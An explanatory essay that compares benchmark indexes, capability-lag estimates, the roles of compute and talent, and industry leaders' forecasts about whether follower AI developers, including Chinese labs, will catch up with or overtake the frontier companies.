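# How soon second-tier AI developers catch up with the leaders, and whether talent or compute limits them

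## What does it take to build a leading AI model?

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training it on text, code and images. Training and running the model takes compute, or processing capacity, which people measure in operations, chips, power or money. It also takes talent, meaning researchers and engineers with the skill and experience to design, train and debug models. A few companies hold or compete for the frontier, the highest level of general capability any model has reached at a given date. A larger group of second-tier developers train large general models of their own and reach each level some time after the leaders. People in the industry disagree about how long this capability lag will last and whether a shortage of chips or of people does more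 to prolong it.

### Who leads and who follows

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. The companies themselves cite the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. Google's model had led until Fable 5.2 appeared, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The margins are thin. The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting, where it computes longest before answering, and that the top models tie one setting lower.

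The second tier trails these companies by very different distances. It consists of Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, maker of Grok), Microsoft, Amazon, the French company Mistral and a sizeable Chinese group that includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Meta would dispute its place on this list. When it released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full in October, its AI chief Alexandr Wang called them "true frontier models" (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). His claim has some support. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, two points below the best model and ahead of OpenAI's and Google's models.

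Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index, adding two tests, upgrading three and dropping others. Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places on the new version, and Google took the sixth. The revision also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters or, in this case, promised to) from 3 points to 12. Much of a developer's apparent position therefore depends on which tasks the testers choose.

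Other measures rank the developers differently. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, Google's models held the top three places in the last week of November and a Meta model came fourth, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had no models in the top ten, and the best Chinese model ranked 22nd. These votes measure what users like, which can differ from what a model can do. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 before either company released a successor. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found Fable 5.1 ahead on programming, by 167 to 164. Whether a company is "second-tier" therefore depends on the date and the measure, and a company can leave the tier or fall back into it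 within months.

### From experiment to product

Work on a model begins long before the final training run that produces it. Researchers propose a change to the model's design, data or training method, try it on a small model, and check whether the gain survives at a larger size. They also generate synthetic data and train models that are never released. People supply the ideas and judge which results to trust, while compute limits how many ideas they can test at once and at what scale. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024, and 12 per cent of Z.ai's and 23 per cent of MiniMax's over one-year periods ending in 2025. In each case most of the money went on something other than final runs, though the estimates cover only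 three companies, have wide error bars, and measure dollars rather than operations.

The next stage is pretraining. The model receives an enormous body of text piece by piece and predicts each next piece, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, roughly the middle of those ranges, would cost about $400 million. The data must be plentiful and clean, so staff spend much effort filtering and mixing it, while others keep the machines working together. In Schneider and Hauser's interview *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (2024), the investor Alessio Fanelli listed algorithm experts,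 systems engineers and hardware experts as separate needs, and remarked that a researcher with an original idea may lack the rest of the stack needed to use it.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user wants. Developers correct this in post-training, first with worked examples and then, increasingly, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Developers create much of the data for this stage themselves. Their staff have to build the environments the model works in, such as a software project with a bug and tests that show whether the model has fixed it, and write graders that the model cannot fool. Most of the compute goes to generating attempts, which uses chips less fully than pretraining does.

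Developers also evaluate their models throughout this process. Benchmarks need experts to write and check the tasks, and compute because a model's score depends on how long it is allowed to work. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, at ten times the cost per task. Safety tests can also keep a model from general release. For example, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. Some comparisons therefore cover only the "released frontier", meaning public models.

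Finally, the company serves the model to customers, which is called inference. Serving brings in revenue and shows developers how people use the model, but it also takes up chips that researchers could otherwise use.

Compute thus has three uses: research (the experiments), final training runs, and serving. For OpenAI in 2024 Epoch AI put research and final runs together at about $5 billion and serving at $1.8 billion. Those figures derive from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and part of the research figure depends on a guess about accounting. By 2025 the split between R&D and serving was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For three other developers Epoch AI has set compute beside staff costs, in millions of dollars:

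| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Compute accounts for more than half of the spending in every column. The Chinese figures come from stock-exchange filings, and Anthropic's come from press reports of its optimistic projections.

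The leaders also differ in how much compute they have. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how each company divides its chips between its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI starts from a guess that the laboratory gets half.

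### Why more compute helps, and what multiplies it

A model with more parameters can store more patterns, and training on more text exposes it to rarer ones. The number of operations needed for training grows with the product of parameters and text, so a company that wants both a larger model and more data needs far more compute. Companies were willing to pay for it because of scaling laws, the finding that each tenfold increase in training compute cuts a model's prediction error by a roughly constant proportion over a very wide range. A developer can fit a curve to the results of small training runs and use it to forecast the error of a large one before paying for it.

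Scaling laws describe prediction error, which is only loosely tied to usefulness, and they assume that the training method stays the same, but methods change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its total spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The final run was smaller because extra spending on post-training had begun to improve models more than extra spending on pre-training, and OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up post-training.

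Algorithmic efficiency is the name for this second source of progress: how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. If a new method reaches last year's capability with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

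effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A laboratory with 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 1 has the same effective compute as one with 2 units and an efficiency of 5. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms raised efficiency by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. They used a simple measure, the training compute needed to match the prediction error of OpenAI's GPT-2, and add that a fuller one would account for scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that some inventions, including the Transformer (the design underlying today's language models), save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The same idea can therefore be worth more to a company with more chips than to a follower with fewer.

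In the model that Cunningham and colleagues set out, efficiency depends on human researchers, the AI systems that assist them, and the compute on which they run experiments. Chips and researchers therefore don't correspond to separate factors in that equation. When a laboratory finds a better training method, observers can credit either its staff or its computing cluster.

A follower can also obtain improvements it did not discover. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Another is spillover, in which knowledge reaches a rival through papers, released models, job moves or talk, without the rival paying for the original research. Shawn Wang, the other guest in the interview by Schneider and Hauser, named San Francisco parties as one channel, and noted that California lets engineers leave for a competitor with what they know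 in their heads. A company can also build on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, without repeating the pretraining. How far these routes carry a follower is disputed.

### What "binding" means, and for whom

Every developer needs both chips and people, so showing that a success required both doesn't show which one limits a developer. When Meta announced its October models, Mark Zuckerberg credited "a large amount of compute and investment" together with "very rigorous scientific work", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. He was surely right, but his remark doesn't show which of them Meta had been short of.

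The binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise progress most if the others stayed fixed. If doubling a laboratory's chips with the same staff would speed it up more than doubling its researchers, at equal quality, with the same chips, then compute is the binding constraint. Economists compare the effects of smaller changes using elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. For example, suppose a hypothetical laboratory's rate of progress has a constant elasticity of 0.6 with respect to compute and 0.3 with respect to researchers. Doubling the chips multiplies the rate of progress by 2<sup>0.6</sup>, about 1.5, and doubling the researchers multiplies it by 2<sup>0.3</sup>, about 1.2. Compute is the binding constraint in this case, though more researchers would still help.

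Elasticities can change. After doubling its chips several times, for example, the same laboratory might not have enough people to use them. Economists have tried to estimate from company data how easily one input can replace the other. Doubling a company's staff by lowering its hiring standards does not test the effect of more talent, because the added researchers must be equally good. The spending figures in the table above do not show whether talent or compute is the limit, because a company may spend little on researchers either when it has all it needs or when it cannot find more worth hiring.

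Whether talent or compute is the limit also depends on whose progress is meant, and arguments about it often confuse a researcher's progress with her company's. Compute limits the work of a researcher who waits days for a turn on the cluster. But her company might still gain more from talent than from chips if the queue is full of poorly chosen experiments, or it might have the chips she needs and prefer to use them to serve customers. Doubling the staff could even make her wait longer while speeding up the company's progress.

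A company can relieve its shortages at the expense of others by hiring a rival's engineers or renting a rival's machines. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now leases part of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Such moves add no chips or researchers to the field as a whole, although researchers who change jobs may spread what they know. The field gains compute when factories make more chips or when AI developers outbid other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there is still room to gain more by outbidding. The field gains experienced researchers as newcomers learn the work, and many of them need time on a large cluster to do so.

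## How far behind are the followers, and how long have they taken to catch up?

Analysts measure capability lag in two ways. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which can only be estimated until the follower gets there. Most published figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) attributes this to the assumptions a forward-looking figure requires about future compute, talent and how much AI will speed up research.

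The two lags agree only when leader and follower improve at the same speed. On an index where both rise steadily,

backward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ leader's rate of progress

forward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ follower's rate of progress

If a leader gains two points a month, a follower eight points behind is four months behind, meaning that the leader was at the follower's current level four months ago. If the follower gains one point a month, it will need eight months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader, at the same pace, will have gained another 16 points.

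### A worked example

To date a lag, analysts need a scale that covers models from different years. The ECI supplies one by combining 41 benchmarks, in Epoch AI's current version. Few models have taken all 41, so Epoch AI fits the statistical model set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each AI model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and a slope, s, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Then

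expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−s(C − D)</sup>)

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 27 per cent, one with 150 should score 50 per cent and one with 160 should score 73 per cent. Epoch AI's software estimates the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the scores observed so far. Epoch AI cautions that only the differences between values are meaningful. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single number is defensible because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same field.

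Judging by the scores in Epoch AI's December 2025 table, DeepSeek's R1 was between 1.1 and 4.3 months behind OpenAI. R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and scores 139.3. The first model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o1, which scores 142.3 and came out on 17 December 2024, 1.1 months before R1. OpenAI's previous best, o1-mini, scores 136.4 and came out on 12 September, 4.3 months before R1. A straight line between the two OpenAI models reaches 139.3 at the end of October, which gives an estimated lag of 2.7 months.

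Counting forward from o1 gives a longer lag. DeepSeek's R1 update of 28 May 2025 scored 141.7, about half a point below o1. DeepSeek passed o1 only with V3.2-Exp on 29 September, 9.4 months after OpenAI released o1. By this count, DeepSeek was more than nine months behind in January 2025, compared with one to four months by the other count.

In July 2026 scaling01 made both calculations for Moonshot's Kimi K3, using an ECI score of 155.5 that he worked out himself from early results. On the backward-looking measure, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the released American models, or about six months when comparing fitted trend lines instead of individual releases. On the forward-looking measure, he expected Chinese models to need 11 months from April 2026 to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 9 to 14. Mythos didn't affect the backward-looking figure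 because K3 was far below its level. A sudden jump by the leader lengthens the forward-looking lag at once, but it lengthens the backward-looking lag only once the follower has passed the leader's old level and still not reached the new one.

### Estimates from four months to eight

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the ECI frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the two averages largely describe the same developers over different periods, and the seven-month average includes their slow early years. I would therefore not attribute the difference to publishing weights.

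The four-month figure also looks short compared with the gap Epoch AI measured in points. That gap averaged eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Part of the mismatch may come from how the lag is dated. Counting from the release of the first closed model that scored above the follower, as with the 1.1 months for R1, gives the shortest lag consistent with the data.

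Other testers report longer lags, and much of the difference seems to come from the choice of tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), home of the government's AI testing centre CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American systems overall, according to Inc. Russia. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on benchmarks with published questions, but eight to ten months behind, similar to NIST's estimate, on benchmarks with secret questions. He suspects that Chinese developers "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to.

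Several widely quoted figures cover only cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this lag because it says the lag gives defenders time to prepare, using the best closed models before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. AISI matched open-weight models with closed ones of similar performance and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The tests included both single tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which also reports that Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate the lag at 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length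 of cyber task that leading models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a lag of that size means that open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long.

In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber ability. He used a cyber version of the ECI that Epoch AI had built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write working exploits. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* later wrongly presented the same figure as the gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The figure covers only cyber ability, and GLM-5.3's general lag could be shorter or longer.

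### The readings of late 2026

Estimates of the gap varied widely in autumn 2026. In September Mozilla put open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence announced that the best Chinese models trailed by a record low of 3 per cent, down from about 9 per cent in May. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores behind that claim, which were 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model on the LiveBench test. This percentage can't be converted into months, because on a test that stops at 100, the last few points can take as long to gain as the previous twenty. Also, only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

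By late November, however, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the current version of the Intelligence Index, according to Tom's Hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47, which is 28 per cent lower. OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored between the two, so Meta, a Western follower, was ahead of every Chinese developer. Tom's Hardware names no other Western follower, so it is unclear where SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral rank on this version.

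The ECI frontier also moved. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, just below the top (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Three weeks later, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its eight-point lead over those two models equals the average gap between open-weight and closed models earlier in the year. In December, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, saw no sign on the ECI that Chinese developers were close to catching up, and argued that the popular belief that they are catching up rests on other things, such as electricity supply.

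### How long past catch-ups took

The table below uses two OpenAI models as milestones: GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, and the full version of o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). It shows the number of months from each milestone's release to a developer's first model with an equal or higher ECI score. The scores are from Epoch AI's December 2025 edition (125.8 for GPT-4 and 142.3 for o1), except the score for Meta's Muse Spark, which is from the May 2026 edition. Numbers in brackets show the result if a model less than one point short also counts as a match.

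| Developer | Matched GPT-4 with | Months | Matched o1 with | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 12 | Claude Opus 4 | 5 (2) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 16 | Muse Spark | 16 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 21 | Grok 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 22 (14) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 9 (5) |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 20 | None by December 2025 | Over 12 |

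Four of the six were much quicker the second time, but some of the entries are fragile, as the brackets show. DeepSeek-V2 missed GPT-4's score by 0.3 points in May 2024, which adds eight months to DeepSeek's time. Epoch AI also dates each model by the version it scored, which may not be the first release. Grok-2 and Mistral Large 2 first appeared in the summer of 2024, and using those dates would cut xAI's and Mistral's times to about 17 and 16 months. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were all founded in 2023, so they spent part of the GPT-4 period setting up a company.

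Matching a milestone also meant different things in the two periods. When Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 after a year, it was level with the frontier because no model in the table had scored higher in the meantime. When DeepSeek passed o1 in September 2025, GPT-5 was already more than five points ahead. Meta took 16 months to match o1, but it did so with Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, far above o1. The first models at that level, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, were only two months old. Meta's best model of the previous year, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 132.7, which shows that a developer can miss a whole stage and then rejoin near the front.

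Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reached a similar result with a different method. They divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), chose benchmarks typical of each, and set the best result on each benchmark to 100. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era, and found that the time roughly halved from one era to the next. Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's release. The updated R1 passed o1-preview in 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

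Three intervals are weak evidence for a general rule, and the third depends on which model is taken as the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5, went unmatched for six months. Their explanation of the pattern is still plausible: a leader opens a new line of research and jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. If so, the gap widens and narrows in a cycle that an average lag doesn't show, and measuring it late in the cycle makes the followers look closer than they usually are.

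### What distorts the figures

Nearly all these lags run from one public release to another, but companies hold finished models back for different lengths of time. The lag in development is

release lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Claude 3 Opus came out 12 months after GPT-4, but GPT-4 had finished training 218 days before its own release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic may therefore have been as much as 19 months behind in development, less any time it held back Claude 3 Opus. More recently, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, a related model. scaling01 guesses that American companies' lead is about a month longer than release dates suggest, because they spend longer on safety testing. But followers also delay releases. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's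 weights because of the model's cyber abilities.

Tveit Ihle's results suggest that followers tune their models to benchmarks more than leaders do, which would make them look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers outside China do this too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls mild tuning the industry standard and says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

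How far K3 trails also depends on the skill tested. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, of which 24 concerned vision or agents, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems absent from Moonshot's list, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. scaling01 ran the same calculation for K3 on two indexes in the same week. It found K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index, which then gave 58 per cent of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Each index is right about what it measures, so a claim that K3 was "six weeks behind" should specify agentic and coding work.

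Error ranges are wide even within one index. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on the ECI, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. At the recent pace of about one point a month, that range spans most of a year. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method meant to give better-justified ranges and to compare two models directly.

Scores also change when the index is revised. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, a gap of 3 points. In November, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 was 18 points. The gap grew partly because the leader had improved and partly because the index was revised in the autumn, so a trend drawn through scores from both versions would be meaningless.

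A more fundamental problem is that equal gaps in points may not mean equal gaps in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data may show only which model is better, not by how much. This objection seriously weakens comparisons based on trend lines or point gaps, but it matters less for lags measured from release dates, which require only the order of the models. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's ECI score rose from 144.6 to 146.5 between the December 2025 and May 2026 editions, but its lag stayed at seven and a half months because the first models above it were still OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

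## What have people at the labs forecast about catching up, and were they right?

A forecast that a follower will "catch up" can mean two things. It can mean that the follower will match today's leader, a fixed level that any developer reaches eventually if it keeps improving. Or it can mean that the follower will overtake the leader, which requires it to improve faster than a leader who is improving too. The time needed to match today's leader is the forward-looking lag. The time needed to draw level depends on the difference between the two speeds. If both progress steadily,

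months to draw level with the leader = gap in points ÷ (follower's rate − leader's rate)

A developer that improves more slowly than the leader never catches up. A developer that is eight points behind and gains 2.5 points a month, while the leader gains two, reaches the leader's current score in about three months but takes 16 months to catch up.

Developers who trail the leaders can catch up over several years by improving slightly faster. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers trailed by seven months on average. If the leaders gain about one point a month, that gap is about seven points, and to close it in four years the Chinese developers would have to gain 1.15 points a month, 15 per cent more than the leaders. However, they would have to keep up that faster pace through every change of method.

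Overtaking the leader takes as long as matching it only if the leader stands still. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a similar case in mind in a September 2026 essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

### Forecasts from 2023 to 2025

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck that Anthropic was using to raise up to $5 billion. Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", because such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. Anthropic was a follower at the time, almost a year away from matching GPT-4. It also had an incentive to make this forecast, which implied that investors who waited would miss the last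 chance to back a leader.

Strictly, this forecast can't be judged yet, because the "subsequent cycles" come after 2026. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were ahead in 2025 and still lead in late 2026. But Meta, whose best model of 2025 was far behind, came within two months of the frontier in April 2026. Anthropic's leaders also no longer talk as if the winners were settled. Amodei campaigns for measures to stop Chinese developers from overtaking, which would be unnecessary if nobody could catch up.

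Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his best-known remark about catching up in New Delhi in June 2023. The investor Rajan Anandan asked him whether three clever engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training them, and that people should try anyway. Many reports left out the $10 million, and Altman complained that they had taken him out of context. He had an obvious interest in discouraging competitors, though the question invited that answer.

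If he meant that nobody could compete with OpenAI, he was wrong within a year. Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 in March 2024, and both Anthropic and Google have since led OpenAI on major indexes. He has been right so far if he meant only a team with $10 million. DeepSeek's claim to have trained its model for about $6 million, which 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts, doesn't prove him wrong. That figure covers only a final training run, which is usually a small part of what a developer spends on research, and DeepSeek had far more than three engineers.

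Two followers made bolder predictions about themselves in July 2024. On 22 July Elon Musk announced on X that xAI had started training on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. He said a cluster of this size would help xAI produce the world's most powerful AI "by every metric" by December. On 23 July Mark Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, with the release of Llama 3.1-405B. He expected Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" starting in 2025, because Llama 2 had been a generation behind and Llama 3 was competitive with the best models. He also compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed rivals. Both men stood to gain from being believed, since Musk was raising money and hiring, and Zuckerberg wanted developers to build on Llama, which they would do more readily if they expected it to lead.

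Zuckerberg's forecast was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's best model of 2025, scored almost ten points lower on the ECI than OpenAI's older o1. Meta came close to leading in October 2026, but by then it had replaced Llama with the Muse models.

Musk's forecast was also wrong, though less so. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, two months after his deadline, and took first place on Arena. On the ECI, however, xAI had no model at o1's level until Grok 4 in July 2025. Grok 4 then put xAI, which was founded only in 2023, at the top of the Intelligence Index for about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5.

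In an earlier forecast, from March 2024, Musk wrote that Grok-2, then in training, should exceed "current AI" on all metrics. That wording set a fixed target, the models of March 2024, and did not predict that Grok-2 would lead at release. Grok-2 roughly matched the leaders of that time, scoring at least as high as GPT-4 on the ECI. But when it came out in August, xAI's own comparison showed newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of it on several tests.

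Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC in April 2025 that Microsoft's strategy was to play "a very tight second" and build models three to six months behind the frontier, because once others have gone first, a company can build a cheaper model for the uses it cares about. Microsoft could wait because it had access to OpenAI's models. But staying behind wasn't entirely its choice. Suleyman said in November 2025 that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had kept it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work) on its own until a new agreement the month before.

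Microsoft's own models have not been a very tight second. MAI-1-preview, its first large model trained entirely in-house, entered Arena's text ranking in 13th place in August 2025, behind models from Mistral and DeepSeek as well as the leaders. A rank can't be converted into months, so this doesn't strictly refute "three to six months", but nothing suggests that Microsoft was that close. In 2026 Suleyman gave up the idea of following the leaders and set a target of 2027 for Microsoft to have its own state-of-the-art models. That forecast can't be judged yet, though Microsoft was still outside Arena's top ten in late November 2026.

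### Will a Chinese company overtake the leaders?

Four Chinese researchers spoke on a panel on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu (Z.ai). The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked them about overtaking the leaders, not just catching up, when he asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called it a dangerous question. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20 per cent, which he called "already very optimistic", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The other translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), gives the same number, but The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported "less than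 20 percent", and that version has spread. Lin's main reason was that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute and used much of it for the next generation of models, while his own team needed most of its compute to serve customers. He said an upset was possible because scarcity forces engineers to get more out of each chip and younger researchers are more willing to take risks.

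Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had just joined Tencent, thought the probability "quite high" but gave no number. He argued that Chinese teams quickly reproduce what others have discovered and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. This is mainly an argument that China can match the leaders. To lead, he said, it would also need better chipmaking machines, business customers willing to pay, and above all more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas. His optimism therefore depends on China meeting conditions that he didn't think it had met yet. Earlier in the discussion, Li asked which company was most likely to lead if a new paradigm emerged by 2027, and Yao named OpenAI. The Decoder attributes to him a timeline of three to five years for catching up, but in both translations that period comes from Li's question.

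Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was also optimistic. He pointed out that the internet began in the United States and that China caught up quickly, with applications such as WeChat becoming world-leading. His example is about applications, though, and a country can lead in applications without training the most capable model.

The most pessimistic remark came from Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, in an earlier talk. ChinaTalk translates it as a warning that the gap "might still be widening", and Geopolitechs as a weaker claim, a doubt that the gap had narrowed. Tang's reason was that Chinese successes with open models attract attention, while most American models are closed. On the panel he said that Chinese company labs were behind in research, but that the new generation and a better business environment gave China a chance.

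Pessimism can be useful to a company, so Lin and Tang are not necessarily more trustworthy for seeming to speak against their companies' interest. Zhipu had floated on the Hong Kong stock exchange that same week, and its founder might have been expected to talk up its prospects. But Tang also suggested that the government could help by giving talented people more time for innovation, and Li ended the session by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI. An audience that has just heard that China is behind for lack of resources is more likely to agree to such requests.

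These forecasts run until 2029 to 2031, so nobody can score them yet. Only Lin's will be easy to score, and Yao's "quite high" can't be scored at all. A common method is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Lin would score 0.04 if no Chinese company leads and 0.64 if one does, while someone who had said 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way. In the first 11 months no Chinese model led the ECI. The evidence on Tang's warning is mixed, because Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July but newer American models then widened it again.

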